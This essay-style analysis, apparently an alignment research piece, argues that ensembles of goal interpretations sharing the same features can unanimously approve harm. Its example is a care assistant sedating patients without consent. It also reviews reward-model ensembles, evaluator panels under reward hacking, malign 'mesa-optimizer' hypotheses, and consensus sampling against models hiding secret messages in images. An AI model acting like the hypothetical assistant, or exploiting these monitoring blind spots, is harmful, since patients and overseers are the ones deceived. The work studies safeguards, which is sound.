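Suppose a nurse and a doctor each write a note about a patient. Both notes correctly record whether the patient consented, and each also contains an unrelated remark. Consent is then a natural latent, because either note reveals it and it is the only thing that links them. Any model that fully explains why the notes agree must represent consent in some form.

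Now suppose that each note records consent incorrectly 10% of the time, independently, and that half of patients consent. Consent still mediates between the notes, but neither note determines it with certainty. After reading one note, Alice still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about consent, down from 1 bit. Bob can use the nurse's note as his latent and predict both notes exactly as well as Alice does, but his latent will differ from the patient's actual consent 10% of the time.

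The theorem tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. With the unreliable notes, this limit is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless. But if the nurse and the doctor each wrote eleven notes with independent errors, a majority vote among either set would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the limit would fall below 0.01 bits. The guarantee is generally strong for concepts that leave many separate traces.

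Wentworth and Lorell's result is limited because many pairs of observations have no natural latent. It also requires the agents to agree in their predictions about both observations. A care assistant that receives neither note has no predictions about them, so the result can't show that the assistant represents consent.

### Convergence and identifiability

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that models increasingly end up with the same concepts. Their "platonic representation hypothesis" holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence for convergence, along with the success of merging separately trained networks. They also point to babies, who can learn a word from a few examples and so must already have a good idea of what it might refer to. They conclude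 that shared concepts are largely the default, though nobody can yet guarantee them.

Convergence would make it easier to translate between models, but models that converge can also leave out the same things. For example, all four of Hara and Suzuki's latent world models seemed to blur the position of the robot's hand. Convergence is also difficult to measure, because a close match between two models may come more from the flexibility of the map between them than from anything they have learned, as with Sutter and colleagues' random networks.

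A separate line of theory concerns identifiability, which is whether data determine the concepts that generated them. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, study data that come in labelled classes, such as pictures of sharks and turtles. Hidden concept variables generate each picture. Sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", while "predator" belongs only to sharks and "shell" only to turtles. Under some technical conditions, a model that fits the data well enough while using as few links between classes and concepts as possible will separate the concepts unique to one class from those of the other. If the classes are diverse enough, it will recover every concept that varies between them, up to relabelling and rescaling. Recovering concepts that are the same in every class, such as lighting, requires further conditions.

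This helps to explain why a model trained only on wards where every patient consents might never form a concept of consent, even if its inputs recorded it. Adding examples of patients who don't consent could fix that. But the theorem assumes that different values of the hidden concepts always produce different observations, so it covers only concepts that a model could recover from its data.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) explicitly make a similar assumption, that the variables driving both prediction and utility are available to the model, either in its observations or by inference from them. For a goal that depends on consent, this assumes away the problem of a missing concept. They don't require data to pick out exactly one world model, which they argue is usually too much to ask. They consider it enough to identify a model up to differences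 that don't affect its predictions or decisions. For example, two models of a table with a red and a blue block might store the blocks in opposite slots and still predict and decide the same things.

### Does consent meet the conditions?

Concepts of value may converge less than concepts of physics. What counts as an electron depends on the environment, which people and machines share, whereas what counts as consent depends on human minds and conventions, such as how old a patient must be to agree to treatment. Two models could agree about every event on a hospital ward and still disagree about which patients consented. But consent also affects what people do. Patients who never agreed to treatment may resist it, complain about it or refuse it next time, so a model that has to predict this behavior has a use for the concept. A model that represents consent won't necessarily pursue it, but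 a candidate interpretation of the model's goal could then refer to it.

Whether consent is a natural latent depends on which observations the two agents share. In the example of the reliable notes, recorded agreement R is different from freely given consent F. A patient who agrees only because a nurse threatened to cancel family visits has given R but not F. Suppose both notes record R and neither mentions the threat. R is then a natural latent between the notes, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other variable that can be determined from each note separately must be a function of R. F isn't a function of R, so at least one of the notes doesn't determine F. A model can therefore explain the notes perfectly with R as its only latent and still be unable to represent the difference between free and forced agreement.

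Pressure to be efficient could make this worse. A natural latent carries the least information that still explains the connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents for this reason. In this example, such a system would keep R and would not need to keep F.

Richer observations could reverse the conclusion. If X₁ were a recording of the conversation and X₂ the patient's account a week later, each might reveal the threat, and F could come close to meeting the redundancy condition. The second observation depends on the patient remembering the conversation and being able to describe it, which is least likely for patients who are heavily sedated or have dementia.

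## Why candidates built from the same features agree

An assistant whose features leave out consent can still have a long list of interpretations of its goal. If all of them approve of sedating a patient who hasn't agreed, the decision looks well checked. The argument that this agreement may mean very little goes as follows:

1. Every candidate is a function of the same features.
2. Some pairs of actions lead to the same features with the same probabilities, but differ in intended value.
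3. The system chooses between actions using only the values that the candidates give them, after subtracting each action's cost.
4. So no candidate can favour the better action for being better, and the system takes the cheaper one.
5. The system keeps only candidates that fit its data, or that are simple, and the data contain no case in which the missing feature made a difference.
6. So the candidates also agree about which features are worth bringing about, and may all rank a harmful action above doing nothing.

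Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 by arithmetic, regardless of the data or the number of candidates. Step 6 also depends on step 5, and different data can overturn it.

### Actions that lead to the same features

Let d be one of the descriptions that φ can produce, and let P(d|a) be the probability that action a leads to a state with that description. A candidate g gives the action an expected value of

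V(a) = Σ P(d|a) g(d)

where the sum runs over all descriptions. If actions a and b lead to every description with the same probability, the two sums match term by term, so V(a) = V(b) for every g.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a special case of this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a learner that imitates a demonstrator whose reward is an unknown weighted sum of features. If the learner's behaviour produces the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights, so the learner doesn't need to find out which reward is right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives an approximate version. If the two lists of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the two behaviours differ in value by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less.

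Agreement between the candidates is useful only if the right reward is a function of the features. Suppose the features are the number of calm patients and the number of kept schedules. A nurse who always asks for consent and an assistant that never does could have the same totals, and every weighting of those features would then give both the same reward.

If two actions give each feature the same average, every weighted sum of the features scores them equally, but other functions may not. Suppose one action leaves the patient calm and keeps the schedule half the time, and does neither the other half. Another action always does exactly one of the two, each half the time. Both c (calm) and k (schedule kept) average 0.5 under either action, so c + k averages 1 for both. But min(c, k), which is 1 only when both features are 1, averages 0.5 for the first action and 0 for the second. Premise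 2 therefore requires the same probabilities, not just the same averages.

### The decision to ask for consent

Suppose an agitated patient would agree to sedation if asked. The assistant has three candidates, c, c + k and min(c, k). Asking takes staff time, which lowers the score by 0.1 under every candidate. The features end up as (1, 1) whether or not the assistant asks before sedating.

| | Ask, then sedate | Sedate without asking |
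|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 1 |
| c + k | 1.9 | 2 |
| min(c, k) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Intended goal | 0.9 | −10 |

Every candidate puts sedating without asking ahead by 0.1. Under the intended goal, the same choice loses 10.9.

Combining the candidates differently doesn't help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) defines three ways of combining the scores of several reward models (networks trained to predict which outputs people prefer). The first takes the mean, which is 1.23 for asking and 1.33 for not asking. The second takes the lowest score, which is 0.9 for asking and 1 for not asking. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. Every score for asking is 0.1 lower than the corresponding score for not asking, so the variance is 2/9 for both actions. The penalties are therefore equal, and not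 asking still scores 0.1 higher.

A vote goes three to none against asking first. A rule that stops the system when the candidates disagree too much will stop both asking first and sedating without asking, or neither. The agreement rule permits both actions at a threshold of 0.5, so the assistant takes the one that scores higher, but at 0.95 it would permit only sedating without asking.

If asking carried no penalty, the two columns would be identical for the candidates. Any rule that uses only those values, however complicated, would then have the same input for both actions and give the same result. Adding more functions of c and k as candidates doesn't help either, because each new row has the same gap of 0.1. Even the candidate −c, which scores calm negatively, gives −1.1 for asking and −1 for not asking.

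The assistant must track whether it has asked, since it takes the penalty for asking into account. If the designers let candidates depend on the action as well as on φ, a candidate could therefore reward asking, and premise 1 would be false. But that candidate would fully reward an assistant that asks and ignores the answer. To penalise this, the candidate would need information about the answer, which these features don't record.

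### Small savings and small differences

A saving of 0.1 determines the choice only because the two actions are otherwise equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

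Their example is a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality. Total value to its designers rises at first, then falls as the system takes attention away from content diversity and community well-being. In the care example, staff time is the limited resource, and time spent asking is taken from the schedule.

The result depends on this competition. If patients who had agreed to sedation needed less supervision afterwards, asking for consent would save time and every candidate would favour it. The assistant would then do the right thing without representing consent, but only as long as asking saved time.

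Premise 2 is also stricter than necessary for the argument. Suppose 3% of the patients sedated without agreeing become visibly upset, so that c is 0 for them. Under candidate c, not asking then has a value of 0.97, which is still above 0.9. Asking would rank higher only if more than 10% became upset. In general, if two actions lead to different features with probability at most p, and a candidate's values span a range R, the values it assigns to the two actions differ by at most pR. A candidate of 20c, with a range of 20, would lose 0.6 from the upset patients and would rank asking higher. So the outcome depends on which candidates are on the list when the features differ slightly, but not when they are identical.

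### Whether real candidates share their features

Premise 1 is an idealisation for most groups of neural networks. Coste and colleagues usually train five reward models from one pretrained network, with identical data and settings. The models differ only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a similar method, which also gives each network a different random half of the data. This method trains every layer of each network, so the networks can end up with different features.

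Each network i then has its own feature map φᵢ. The forced tie remains if none of these maps separates the two actions, which is certain when both actions produce the same inputs. In that case, using five networks instead of one doesn't help. But if the input includes the nurse's notes, one network might detect signs of consent that the others ignore, and could then score the action without consent lower. Designers who want candidates that can disagree about consent should therefore first check whether the inputs contain evidence of it, because varying the networks can't add missing information.

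### Agreement that depends on the data

The tie between asking and not asking is harmful mainly if the assistant also prefers sedating the patient to leaving them agitated. The three candidates give state s2 (sedated without agreeing) values of 1, 2 and 1, and state s3 (agitated, no sedation) values of 0, 1 and 0. All three therefore rank s2 above s3, while the intended goal ranks s3 ten points above s2.

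The features don't force the candidates to agree. The candidate −c gives s2 a value of −1 and s3 a value of 0, which is the intended order. If −c were on the list, the agreement rule could stop the assistant from sedating the patient. It isn't on the list because the training data correctly rate s1, in which the patient agreed to sedation, above s3, and −c does not.

The comparison matters more when patients can refuse. Suppose half of them would refuse and the assistant respects their answer. Asking then leaves half the patients calm and half agitated, so under candidate c, asking is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while sedating everyone without asking is worth 1. The two actions no longer lead to the same features, and the difference now actively counts in favour of the harmful one, because patients who refuse stay agitated.

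Riddle (1998) points out in lecture notes on concept learning that if a learner admits every possible concept, the concepts that fit its examples always split evenly on an example it hasn't seen. If (1, 1) is marked good and (0, 1) bad, four of the assistant's 16 yes-or-no concepts fit. Two of them classify (1, 0), a calm patient and a missed schedule, as good and two as bad, so the agreement rule would make the assistant stop and ask its designers.

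But s2 has the description (1, 1), which is already labeled good in the data, so the assistant doesn't see it as new, and all four remaining concepts classify it as good. Admitting every function therefore protects against unfamiliar features, but not against unfamiliar facts that produce familiar features.

A preference for simple candidates can produce agreement even about a description with no label. Suppose (1, 1) is unlabelled, (1, 0) is labelled good, and both descriptions without calm are labelled bad. Two concepts fit these labels, "calm" and "calm with the schedule not kept". A system that keeps only the simpler one will classify (1, 1) as good.

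Asking the designers more questions may not help, because the system chooses its questions using the features it has. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with the tank classifier that learned to detect bright photographs. The system might show its user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know the patterns are meant to test brightness, marks them all as "not tanks", and the system learns to require a brighter picture. Similarly, the care assistant might ask whether a calm patient is worth a missed schedule, but it has no means of asking whether consent matters.

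### What happens when the data include sedation without consent

Now suppose that half the labelled sedations were without consent, and that the labels are correct ratings on the intended scale. A candidate fitted by least squares then scores sedation at −4.5, below the 0 for leaving the patient agitated. All the fitted candidates again agree, this time on never sedating anyone. This is safe, but it rules out the good option of sedating with consent, which is worth 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for asking. The candidates score that option at −4.6, because asking first still ends in (1, 1).

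Fewer bad cases than this are enough to change the decision. If a share p of the sedations had consent, the fitted value is 11p − 10, so the candidates will reject sedation once slightly more than 9% of the labelled cases lacked consent.

The type of label also matters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", information that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the learner's input. They confirm that least-squares ratings converge to the average value over the hidden context. They also prove that when reward models are trained on comparisons, as they usually are, and people only choose the better of two options, the standard method ranks options by Borda count. This score from voting theory is the average probability that an option wins a comparison.

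In the care example, sedation wins the comparison with leaving the patient agitated if the patient consented, and loses otherwise. Candidates trained on these comparisons will therefore all favour sedation once more than half the patients consented. At 60%, they would favour it even though its average value is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. The comparisons record which outcome is better but not by how much, so they omit the fact that sedation without consent is ten times as bad as sedation with consent is good.

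Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The few students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

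Candidates may disagree when fitted to a small dataset but agree when fitted to a larger one. Suppose each candidate is fitted to a random half of 20 rated sedations, one of them without consent. Candidates whose half omits the bad case value sedation at 1, while those whose half includes it typically value sedation close to zero or below. With 2,000 sedations, 100 of them without consent, almost every half contains about 50 bad cases, and the candidates all value sedation near 0.45. More data of the same kind has made them agree on sedation, although one patient in twenty did not consent.

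### Correct agreement and shared mistakes in the labels

Candidates can also agree because they are right. Candidate c is right on a ward where a doctor checks consent before every sedation, because s2 never occurs there. On a ward without the doctor, it gives the same values but is wrong about s2. The assistant cannot tell from the candidates' values which ward it is on.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for panels of AI judges. They write each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. Adding some amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same. A unanimous score of 1 for sedation could therefore reflect a quality of 1 and no errors, or a quality of −10 and an error of 11 in every judge. They conclude that neither the scores nor the disagreement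 between judges can reveal an error that all of them share. Finding it takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. Their proof doesn't depend on the source of the error, so it also covers judges with different features.

Mistaken labels are another possible source. Suppose the staff who rate the training cases see nothing wrong with sedating patients who haven't agreed, and give s2 a rating of +1. Even an assistant with a feature for consent would then learn candidates that ignore it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse the equivalent problem for juries. In the classical theory, a majority of independent and competent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List prove that if the jurors all rely on the same evidence, the probability that the majority is right converges only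 to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, so adding jurors does little to protect against a forged letter that they all read.

Shared labels and missing features need different fixes. If the features record consent, correcting the labels is enough, because the candidates can then give s1 a value of +1 and s2 a value of −10. If the features don't record consent, the same corrections push the values of both states towards a common average, and the assistant may stop sedating anyone. Adding a feature for consent doesn't help while the labels still treat s2 as good. A developer who sees only that the candidates agree can't tell which fix to make, and may need both.

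### When agreement is still evidence

Agreement does sometimes count as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, describes someone who steps on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. The person should believe them, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way. Harris notes that this reasoning assumes no systematic error, which is reasonable for scales that were made separately.

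She doubts that it carries over to scientific models that share a core of assumptions. The scales agree because the person's weight causes their readings, but no such process connects the truth of a conclusion to the models that imply it. Candidate interpretations are in a similar position, since their agreement on sedation doesn't come from anyone checking whether sedation was acceptable.

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a more modest use of agreement. In ecologists' standard model of predators and prey, a poison that affects both species reduces the predators but increases the prey. The result still holds if the model is changed so that prey can hide. Lehtinen argues that this should raise confidence that the result depends on the core of the model, how the two populations affect each other, and not on the assumption about hiding. By the same reasoning,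 the agreement between c, c + k and min(c, k) supports the claim that if only calm and the schedule matter, sedation is right however one weighs the two. It does not test whether only those two things matter.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a further result adds support if it helps rule out an explanation that the earlier results did not. Here the rival explanation is that the candidates agree because their features leave something out. Another function of the same features would agree whether or not something was left out, so its agreement can't rule out that explanation. A candidate from a system that also hears the patient might disagree if consent were missing, so its agreement would add some support.

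Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed plans are harmful, the features reveal the harm in 10 of them, and at least one candidate objects to each of those 10. If all the candidates approve the other 90 plans, 10 of the approved plans are harmful, so requiring agreement cuts the chance of harm from 20% to about 11%. Adding more candidates built from the same features can't reduce it further, but better features could. If they revealed the harm in 18 of the 20 harmful plans, the chance would fall to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

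So agreement is good evidence against harms that the features would reveal and at least one candidate would count as bad, but no evidence against other harms. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't favour harmful plans in its proposals. Asking lowers a plan's score, so a planner that looks for high scores will tend to find plans that avoid it, and hidden harms may be more common among those plans than among plans in general.

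Most real candidates share some of their errors but not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that voters who never communicate still tend to make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language and concepts. Afrin and Shihab work out what such overlap does to an average of J judges. If the judges' errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

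σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Ten judges reduce the variance to a tenth if ρ = 0 and don't reduce it at all if ρ = 1. If ρ = 0.5, ten judges reduce it as much as about 1.8 independent judges would, and adding more judges never reduces it further than two independent ones would.

Choosing among more responses can cancel even this benefit. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K responses and picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the average overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v is the variance of the average error. With ρ = 0.5, using an unlimited number of judges instead of one halves v. Squaring K doubles log K and cancels this gain, so the bound is the same for an unlimited panel with 10,000 responses as for one judge with 100.

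## Guarantees that assume one candidate is right

Some methods for acting under uncertainty about a goal come with a proof that the system will make few or no serious mistakes. These proofs usually assume realizability, which means that the set of hypotheses the system considers, H, contains the function that produces the correct answers, h* (h* ∈ H). A Bayesian system, which gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it on evidence, must start with a probability above zero for the true hypothesis, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

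When φ erases a distinction that the intended goal depends on, no function of φ equals that goal, so realizability fails. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on where its proof uses realizability.

### Eliminating hypotheses one by one

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a simple version of the learner that outputs ⊥ ("I don't know") when its hypotheses disagree. This learner has a finite set of hypotheses, receives labels without errors, and deletes every hypothesis that a label contradicts.

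Suppose the care assistant starts with the candidates c, c + k and min(c, k). Its designers want patients to be calm, don't mind a missed schedule, and object strongly to sedation without consent.

| Patient | Features (c, k) | c | c + k | min(c, k) | Assistant's output | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sedated with consent | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |
| 2. Agitated, not sedated | (0, 1) | 0 | deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
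| 3. Sedated with consent, schedule missed | (1, 0) | 1 | deleted | 0 | ⊥ | 1 |
| 4. Sedated without agreeing | (1, 1) | 1 | deleted | deleted | 1 | −10 |

The learner can output ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, and each ⊥ leads to at least one of them being deleted. After |H| − 1 deletions only one hypothesis is left, so the learner never outputs ⊥ again. With three candidates the limit is two, which the assistant reaches at patient 3.

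Unlike this argument, the proof that the answers are correct uses realizability. If h* is in H, no label ever deletes it, so whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, they agree with h*. That reasoning fails for patient 4, and the assistant is wrong by 11 without any sign of doubt. The error also goes uncorrected, because in this framework the learner receives a label only when it says ⊥.

Li and colleagues require the limit on ⊥s to hold even when h* is missing, and note that the outputs then need not be accurate. So a system that asks fewer and fewer questions may have learned the goal, or it may have run out of hypotheses that disagree.

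The algorithm can sometimes detect that h* is missing. If patient 4 had come first, the three hypotheses would have predicted 1, 2 and 1, so the assistant would have asked, and the label of −10 would have eliminated all three. An empty list proves that h* was never on it. But whether the list empties depends on the order of the patients, and it can't empty when the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". With two labels, the assistant asks only when at least one remaining hypothesis predicts each label, so at least one survives whichever label comes back.

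Designers could try to make realizability more plausible by enlarging H, but the learner can then need many more questions. One example is the class of rules that require every feature in some set to be present. With n yes-or-no features, a learner that is free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes on such rules, but one that must never be wrong may need to output ⊥ on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. If H includes every function of the features, the learner has to ask about every description once, and consent is still not one of the features.

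When labels are noisy, Li and colleagues' learner can estimate a fixed probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, and it outputs ⊥ at most about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times, which is 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose one in ten of the patients with features (1, 1) was sedated without agreeing. The assistant can't see consent, so the "unacceptable" labels look like random noise. It asks 185 times, concludes that sedation is acceptable about 90% of the time, and stops asking. As long as the rate stays at 90%, one could even call the problem realizable, since some hypothesis has the right rate. But the guarantee covers only the rate, not which patients are in the other 10%. If the assistant's own behaviour changes the rate, for instance because staff stop checking consent once it takes over, the guarantee no longer covers the rate either.

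### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and colleagues apply this framework to ambiguous goals. In the problem they call inductive ambiguity identification, a system should detect when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and ask a person only then. Unlike most other methods for choosing which questions to ask, "knows what it knows" learning doesn't assume that new cases resemble the old ones, which matters if the world reacts to the system. In the tank example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learn that a classifier is in use.

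They regard realizability as a strong assumption and doubt that Bayesian methods avoid the difficulty. A Bayesian tank classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically become unsure about a bright photograph of an American tank. But the classifier must have that variable, and they think getting the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

Jessica Taylor, the lead author, gave an example in an online discussion. A medical system starts with four hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, a measure of how long and how healthily people live) are good, and QALYs are bad. The system asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the programmer says yes, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good". It then asks whether killing everyone is good, since that would also end cancer. The programmer says no, which leaves only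 "QALYs are good". Taylor warned that the method works very badly if the intended hypothesis isn't in the set. If it is in the set and nobody deletes it by mistake, the system will either find it or report that it is unsure.

The system in her example, if it maximises QALYs, would treat a patient by force whenever this added enough healthy years. If the programmers also care about consent, the winning hypothesis is wrong, but the system has no queries left to put to them.

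Theorists still assume that one candidate is right. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that learns from people's judgements to pick a good response from several written by an existing model. Each hypothesis is a reward function that marks every response as good or bad, and they assume that the set of hypotheses contains the true one. They define the set's "alignment dimension" as the largest number of pairs of responses for which every way of labelling one response in each pair good and the other bad matches some reward function in the set. They prove that a system can learn to pick good responses if and only if this number is finite.

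The 16 yes-or-no functions of "calm" and "schedule kept" have an alignment dimension of 2, because four descriptions form only two separate pairs. Adding a feature for consent gives eight descriptions and a dimension of 4. By this criterion, the set without consent is perfectly learnable, even though no function in it distinguishes s1 from s2. The theorem concerns how hard it is to find the right function in a set, and it assumes the set contains that function.

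### Imitating a person and asking when models disagree

A system could avoid interpreting goals by imitating a trusted person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that keeps a probability for each of many models of the person and updates these probabilities whenever the person acts. At each step, it shortlists every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to act instead.

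Suppose three shortlisted models of a nurse assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to sedating, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to waiting. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability any of the models assigns it, so it sedates with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.1. It asks the nurse with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model of the person is in the set, with a starting probability w above zero. They prove that it stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that is 99%. They also prove that, over an unlimited lifetime, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have an expected sum of at most

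A α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions. The imitator may go on asking for ever, but it will do so less and less often. Their main result is that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting the whole time, it stays unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the true model stays on the shortlist. As w falls to zero, each of these bounds becomes useless.

In their toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It has about half a million models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, with a request in about three eighths of the steps, it asked for help around 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The theory guarantees much less. If all the models start out equally likely, its bound on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum can't exceed the number of time steps. The experiment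 included the true model by design, so it doesn't test what happens when that model is missing.

A missing concept limits this guarantee. Suppose nine in ten agitated patients agree to be sedated, a nurse sedates all of those and no others, and the imitator's records show only whether she sedated each patient. The imitator learns to sedate 90% of patients at random. Its record looks just like hers, but it sedates 9% of its patients against their will, which she never does. The theorem covers only events that can be defined in terms of recorded actions and observations, and sedation without consent isn't one of them.

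If those patients complained later, the complaints would be on record. But the theorem also requires that an action have the same effects whoever chooses it, and this would be false if only the patients the imitator sedated complained.

### Demski's objection and Cohen's reply

Cohen and colleagues wanted to limit the harm from hypotheses that are themselves agents (called "mesa-optimizers" in alignment research), which might predict the person correctly until a good moment to mislead the system. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing their result, argues that realizability is easier to satisfy in imitation learning than in most settings. An agent that models the whole world would have to model the computer it runs on, but an imitator only has to model a person, and the imitator can be bigger than that person.

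The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the method needs a strong form of realizability. The true hypothesis must be in the set and stay near the top of the ranking. Otherwise the system drops it, and the bad hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer. He thought no realistic hypothesis would contain complete knowledge. In his example, the system imitates a woman called Sally. A benign hypothesis happens to include her opinions about flowers, and a malign one includes her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes a big part of Sally's life, the benign hypothesis predicts badly and the system drops it. The same could happen to every benign hypothesis.

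Cohen replied that the chance of losing the true hypothesis doesn't build up with each new surprise, since his bound covers all time at once. He accepted that this relies on realizability, but thought that ignorance would affect malign and benign hypotheses equally. For every malign hypothesis that accounts for butter, there should be a benign one that does too, and a system that can generate new hypotheses could combine the one about butter with the one about flowers. He thought the important factor was how much probability malign hypotheses have relative to benign ones. He didn't claim to have a method that reliably generates the benign ones.

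This is a reasonable answer to the Sally example, in which somebody on the list knows each fact, but it doesn't work when a concept is missing from every hypothesis. Hypotheses about calm and schedules can't be combined into one about consent, and hypotheses that all leave out consent will agree on a harmful action even if none of them is malign.

The two also disagreed about neural networks. Demski pointed out that training typically produces one network at a time, so a system that consults N hypotheses would need about N times as much compute, and that repeating the same training may reproduce the same flaws. Cohen answered that the problem then becomes how to extract diverse models from a neural network, which he thought might be solvable.

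The system may also have to ask too many questions. A commenter on the forum post gives an example with N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, nobody knows which, all the wrong hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the right one. The system has to ask every time, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed, but thought it very unlikely that wrong hypotheses would fail one at a time in the real world. Another commenter sketches a method that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is an upper limit on the total probability of malign hypotheses and δ is a lower limit on the probability of the true one. This method needs far fewer questions when ε/δ is small, but δ still has to be above zero.

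### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several generative models of which some may be unsafe. They are concerned with harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. Their algorithm takes k models and a number s of them that are supposed to be safe, without being told which. It works in rounds:

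1. Pick a model at random and generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have given to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, try again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

With k = 3 and s = 2, if the models give an output probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.298, it has a 1% chance of being accepted, because only one model was likely to produce it. If they all give it 0.1, it is certain to be accepted.

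Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the chance that their algorithm produces one is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The guarantee doesn't require specifying which outputs are unsafe or assuming anything else about the models. But the algorithm often gives no answer if the models' outputs rarely overlap, which the researchers consider a crucial limitation for today's language models.

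They tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an unsafe picture, and with R = 4 it always returned a picture. The test was easy because the unsafe source always produced one fixed picture that the other two would almost never produce. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

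Suppose three care assistants propose plans, and each gives "sedate without asking" a probability of 0.9 and "ask first" a probability of 0.1. Because all three assign the same probability to each plan, the average of the s smallest probabilities equals the average of all three. The algorithm therefore accepts the first plan it draws, and chooses "sedate without asking" 90% of the time. With R = 4, the theorem limits the risk only to 3.6, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

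If the designers replace one of the three models with an assistant that hears the patient and gives "sedate without asking" a probability of 0.01, the result depends on s. With s = 1, the combined system sedates without asking about 3.4% of the time, asks first 34% of the time and gives no answer 63% of the time. With s = 2, it still sedates without asking about 79% of the time, because the average for the two safest models now includes one that lacks the concept. So at least one model must be safe, and the designers must not overestimate how many are.

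Kalai and colleagues don't claim the method solves this problem. They distinguish misalignment, in which a system understands what people want but pursues something else, from misspecification, in which it fails to capture what they want, and they recommend consensus sampling mainly for misalignment. For example, a safe model should almost never hide a secret message, so multiplying that risk by R does little harm. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on the same work, Kalai (2025) grants that the guarantee is poor if none of the models is safe, and leaves how to get good models to other researchers.

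A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes "reliable consensus sampling", which tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task. This could help against one model that behaves differently from the rest, but not against three assistants that share an omission, because the omission would not set any of them apart.

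### A Bayesian bound on harm

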